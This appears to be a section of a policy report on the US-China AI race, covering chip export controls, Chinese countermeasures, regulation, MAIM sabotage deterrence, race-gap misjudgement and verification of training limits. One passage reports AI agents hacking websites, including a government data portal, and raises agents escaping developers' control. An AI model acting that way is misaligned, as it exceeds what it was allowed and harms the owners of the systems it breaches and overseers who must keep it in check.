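Nationality overlaps with other differences between developers. The three companies with the highest index scores are rich and keep their best models closed. The Chinese companies have less computing power, and many of their best-known models are open-weight. Mistral, which is also small by American standards and publishes many of its models' weights, scored lower than all three Chinese companies. Resources and open release therefore probably explain part of the gap between the United States and China. Good funding does not guarantee a high score, however, because xAI is well funded and still failed.

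A developer's country probably matters most for outside scrutiny. A Chinese company that wanted to publish every incident might need to consult the authorities, and few independent groups in China have the money to check its work. A new manager could not easily change either of these. Companies have more control over how strong their models' safeguards are, as the difference between GLM-5.2 and earlier Chinese models suggests.

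The leading company may matter as much as the leading country. Anthropic's index score is three times Z.ai's, but xAI scores lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A scenario that assumes more careful development under an American lead would be less convincing if xAI were the leader.

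## How governments act on the belief that location decides the outcome

A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others has reasons to act long before anyone builds it. It can deny its rival chips, which gives the rival a reason to make its own. Both governments can guard their secrets, try to steal each other's, and delay rules that might slow their companies. If one side seems about to win, the other can threaten its data centres. American and Chinese officials have taken most of these steps since 2025, though less consistently than the belief would require.

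### Denying a rival chips and models

Governments can withhold chips more easily than any other part of AI development, but each restriction leaves a way around it, so the next one tends to be wider. Fudan University in Shanghai describes American controls growing this way. The first Trump administration blocked particular companies and transactions, the Biden administration turned those measures into a general system, and in November 2026 the second Trump administration extended it to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

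The new rule requires a licence to supply a data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, the roughly 300 servers a Chinese company rented in Malaysia in 2025 would have held about 2,400 chips, or about three times the limit.

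Chinese companies tried to book overseas capacity before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). They had a lot to lose, since the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

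However, the US government has not always acted as if chips would decide everything. It allows limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under licence. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. A government certain that a lead of a few months would decide the balance of power for the rest of the century would probably not have relaxed its controls during trade talks.

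The US government can also withhold models. Its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers a worldwide requirement on such grounds unprecedented, and reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Anthropic had already barred majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, as Chhabra told the Senate, so much of the order's new effect fell on users from other countries, including US allies. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a column in the state-run China Daily, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics.

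### China's countermeasures and self-sufficiency

A country that fears losing its supplies can build its own industry and look for something to withhold in return, and China has done both. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls. These minerals go into semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. China suspended the ban that November as part of the truce.

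China did not automatically retaliate again after the American rule on rented chips, though it still could. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. But a week later China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient and still had "many options". Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a fight before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

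Whether American controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency is harder to establish. An analyst quoted in *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, says that blockades force Chinese companies to speed up their own research. Chhabra argues that China wanted independence anyway. He points to its "dual circulation" strategy, which he describes as an attempt to free China from foreign supplies while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. Both have an interest in their answer, since the analyst wants the controls removed and Chhabra wants them tightened. Both could also be right, because China could have chosen self-sufficiency for its own reasons and then pursued it faster because of the controls. Beijing's instruction to its AI companies to hold off buying the H200 is consistent with either account.

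### Secrecy and theft

The more a lead is worth, the more each side gains by hiding its methods and copying the other's. Secrecy makes it harder for either government to tell how close its rival is, so suspicion can grow without much evidence.

In September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China has rejected such accusations as baseless, according to Prof G Media's *Battle for AI Supremacy Enters a Tense New Phase*. Distillation is less serious than the theft of a model's weights in the *AI 2027* scenario.

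Suspicion alone can affect policy. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the company had lost any secrets. The reports still strengthened calls in Washington for tighter controls. Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, got his job back on 23 November with Trump's help.

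China has become more protective too. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April 2026. In July, according to a Financial Times headline listed in the Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China* (2026), Beijing was consulting companies on how to stop the West from acquiring its advanced technologies and leading start-ups. But in November Chinese developers were still publishing the weights of some of their best models, which a government intent on secrecy would not want.

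### Reluctance to regulate at home

A government that believes coming second would be a disaster can see any rule that slows its own companies as helping its rival. Amodei's September 2026 proposal to pace frontier development showed how influential this reasoning had become.

Trump rejected the proposal within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he then called the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". In other posts, quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he said the government already had great criminal and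 regulatory power over AI companies. He also claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on different grounds. He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits if Anthropic's products enabled a serious cyberattack. He wrote that companies that found their own models frightening could slow down without anyone's permission. This does not address Amodei's point that a company slowing down alone will lose ground to its competitors.

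Chinese officials and state media focused on a different part of Amodei's plan, in which he asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation will only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI. Chinese state media thus treated a slowdown as a way to hold China back, while Trump thought the US could lose to China by slowing down.

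Trump's reply fits the prediction that governments in a race avoid regulation, but other American actions fit it less well. The June order against Anthropic disrupted a leading American company far more than most safety rules would have. Also in June, Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. His administration is willing to intervene case by case but resists binding rules for all companies. China, which is behind, already requires official approval for many public AI services, so a country can believe it is in an AI race and still regulate.

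The size of the US lead did not make Trump more cautious. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he puts it at a year or more, well above most measurements. Aschenbrenner's argument implies that a leader that far ahead could give up some of its lead to work on safety, but Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Threatening a rival's project

A government that is losing a race it considers decisive may try to stop the winner by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose using this danger to keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack because both would be destroyed.

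Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might start with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects that they don't attack in a panic.

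Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model for this because a missile launch is unmistakable, while an AI project can move from ordinary commercial work towards a decisive advantage without any visible event. Rivals can probably detect a huge data centre, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but they can't tell from its power consumption how capable the model inside is, so they might attack a harmless training run or wait until it is too late.

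Sabotage is also easier to recover from than a nuclear strike. The target can repair its machines, keep copies of the model elsewhere or move its computing power to a guarded site, as China does in *AI 2027*. The attacker would therefore have to strike repeatedly, and each strike could start a war with a nuclear power. That makes the threat hard to believe unless the attacker is sure that superintelligence would be decisive. Barnett and Scher included a similar arrangement among their scenarios and rated its risk of war as high.

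Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that the danger already existed, and that if rivals would attack a project that was about to win, it is better for everyone to know the rules beforehand. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) advises that any American government project prepare for a nuclear-armed rival to threaten strikes against it.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted MAIM. Accidents are a more immediate problem, because agents that escape their developers' control could look like the first stage of deliberate sabotage. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if American agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, or the reverse. He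 says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not under attack. Such a mistake becomes more dangerous the more clearly a government has promised to answer sabotage with force.

### Misjudging how close the race is

All these reactions depend on what governments believe about the race, and those beliefs can be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the Manhattan Project as a warning. Several of its scientists later concluded that misjudging German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. For example, it accepted a small risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

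Western observers have also overestimated Chinese AI. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. Observers overestimated Chinese models again in July 2026, when *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks. American and British testers later put Moonshot's model about six months behind in cybersecurity.

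Some experts have also overestimated the US lead. According to Chow, some thought in 2022 that the United States was at least three years ahead, but the longest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 was 14 months.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows why the direction of the error matters. It sets the leader's safety level equal to the gap divided by hostility. The table assumes a hostility of 0.5 and a rival that knows the true gap.

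| True gap | Gap the leader believes in | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Leader | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Rival | About 30% |

A leader that wrongly believes the race is close quadruples the chance of disaster and gains nothing, because it would have won anyway. A leader that wrongly feels secure chooses a safety level of 0.8 and loses, because its rival can then win with a level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster in that case is lower than if the leader had known the truth. A government that cares mostly about winning will therefore prefer to overestimate its rival, even though that mistake is more dangerous for everyone else.

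People who build AI may have the same preference, since fear of a rival brings them money and freedom. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that any government AGI project leave the assessment of Chinese progress to a separate body, whose analysts would have no stake in going faster. They would study data centres' power use, chip smuggling and the work of important researchers. In July 2026 Washington seemed far from having this kind of assessment. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow.

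### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Despite their rivalry, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. Before the summit Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

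The talks became a little more specific in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its rule on rented chips. Xi repeated his call for human control and asked for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, but the meeting still went ahead, so new chip controls do not necessarily end talks on safety.

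The channel's value will depend on details that neither government has published. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, which gives some support to the view that a lead helps diplomacy. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

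The two countries worry about many of the same things. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds four dangers that recur in the policies of the major powers:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help with biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of people on a very large scale
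- AI systems that their operators cannot reliably control

Chinese guidance and a draft American bill also use similar thresholds of training computation, around 10²⁶ operations, to identify the most powerful models. The article suggests a common definition of a serious incident, which would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control. The planned channel could use this definition. But the governments agree more about the dangers than about what developers must do. The American bill is only a draft, the American testing scheme is voluntary, and much of the Chinese material is guidance.

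Wider initiatives have struggled to include both the United States and China. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six other countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

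Britain may have a better chance of reaching both the United States and China, because both belong to the G20 and Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China have already signed G20 principles that discourage AI-specific laws, so they may prefer a compact that creates no binding duties.

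### What a verified agreement would need

Governments can run an incident channel without inspecting each other's data centres, but they would need inspections to enforce a limit on training. Each would want to know where the other's advanced chips were and what they were computing.

Inspectors could look for hidden data centres by comparing the declared ones with power records and satellite images. Checking what the chips are doing is much harder than finding them. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it with nuclear inspections, where measuring uranium enrichment helps distinguish a civilian programme from a military one. A forbidden training run leaves no comparable physical trace, so inspectors would have to monitor computations as they happened, or the chips would have to block forbidden ones.

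Engineers have proposed several ways to build such limits into chips. A chip might need a renewable licence to operate, or be able to connect only to a fixed group of other chips. More flexible devices could enforce whatever rules the two countries agreed on. Supporters think they could build convincing prototypes of these devices in about 18 months, but RAND estimates that developing and installing hardware controls could take several years. Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months, so an agreement in time to prevent one would have to rely on cruder checks.

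Export controls make this kind of verification harder. RAND studied licences and connection limits mainly as a way to strengthen American export controls, which gives China a reason to distrust these mechanisms. Washington has reportedly hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments (The Tech Portal). As China switches to its own chips, American manufacturers will be able to build controls into fewer of the machines it uses. A joint design that each country's engineers could examine would solve part of this problem.

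The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War. In 1988, 14 years after signing a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests, they jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an American national laboratory to begin comparable work on AI, outside the most secret projects so that foreign scientists can take part.
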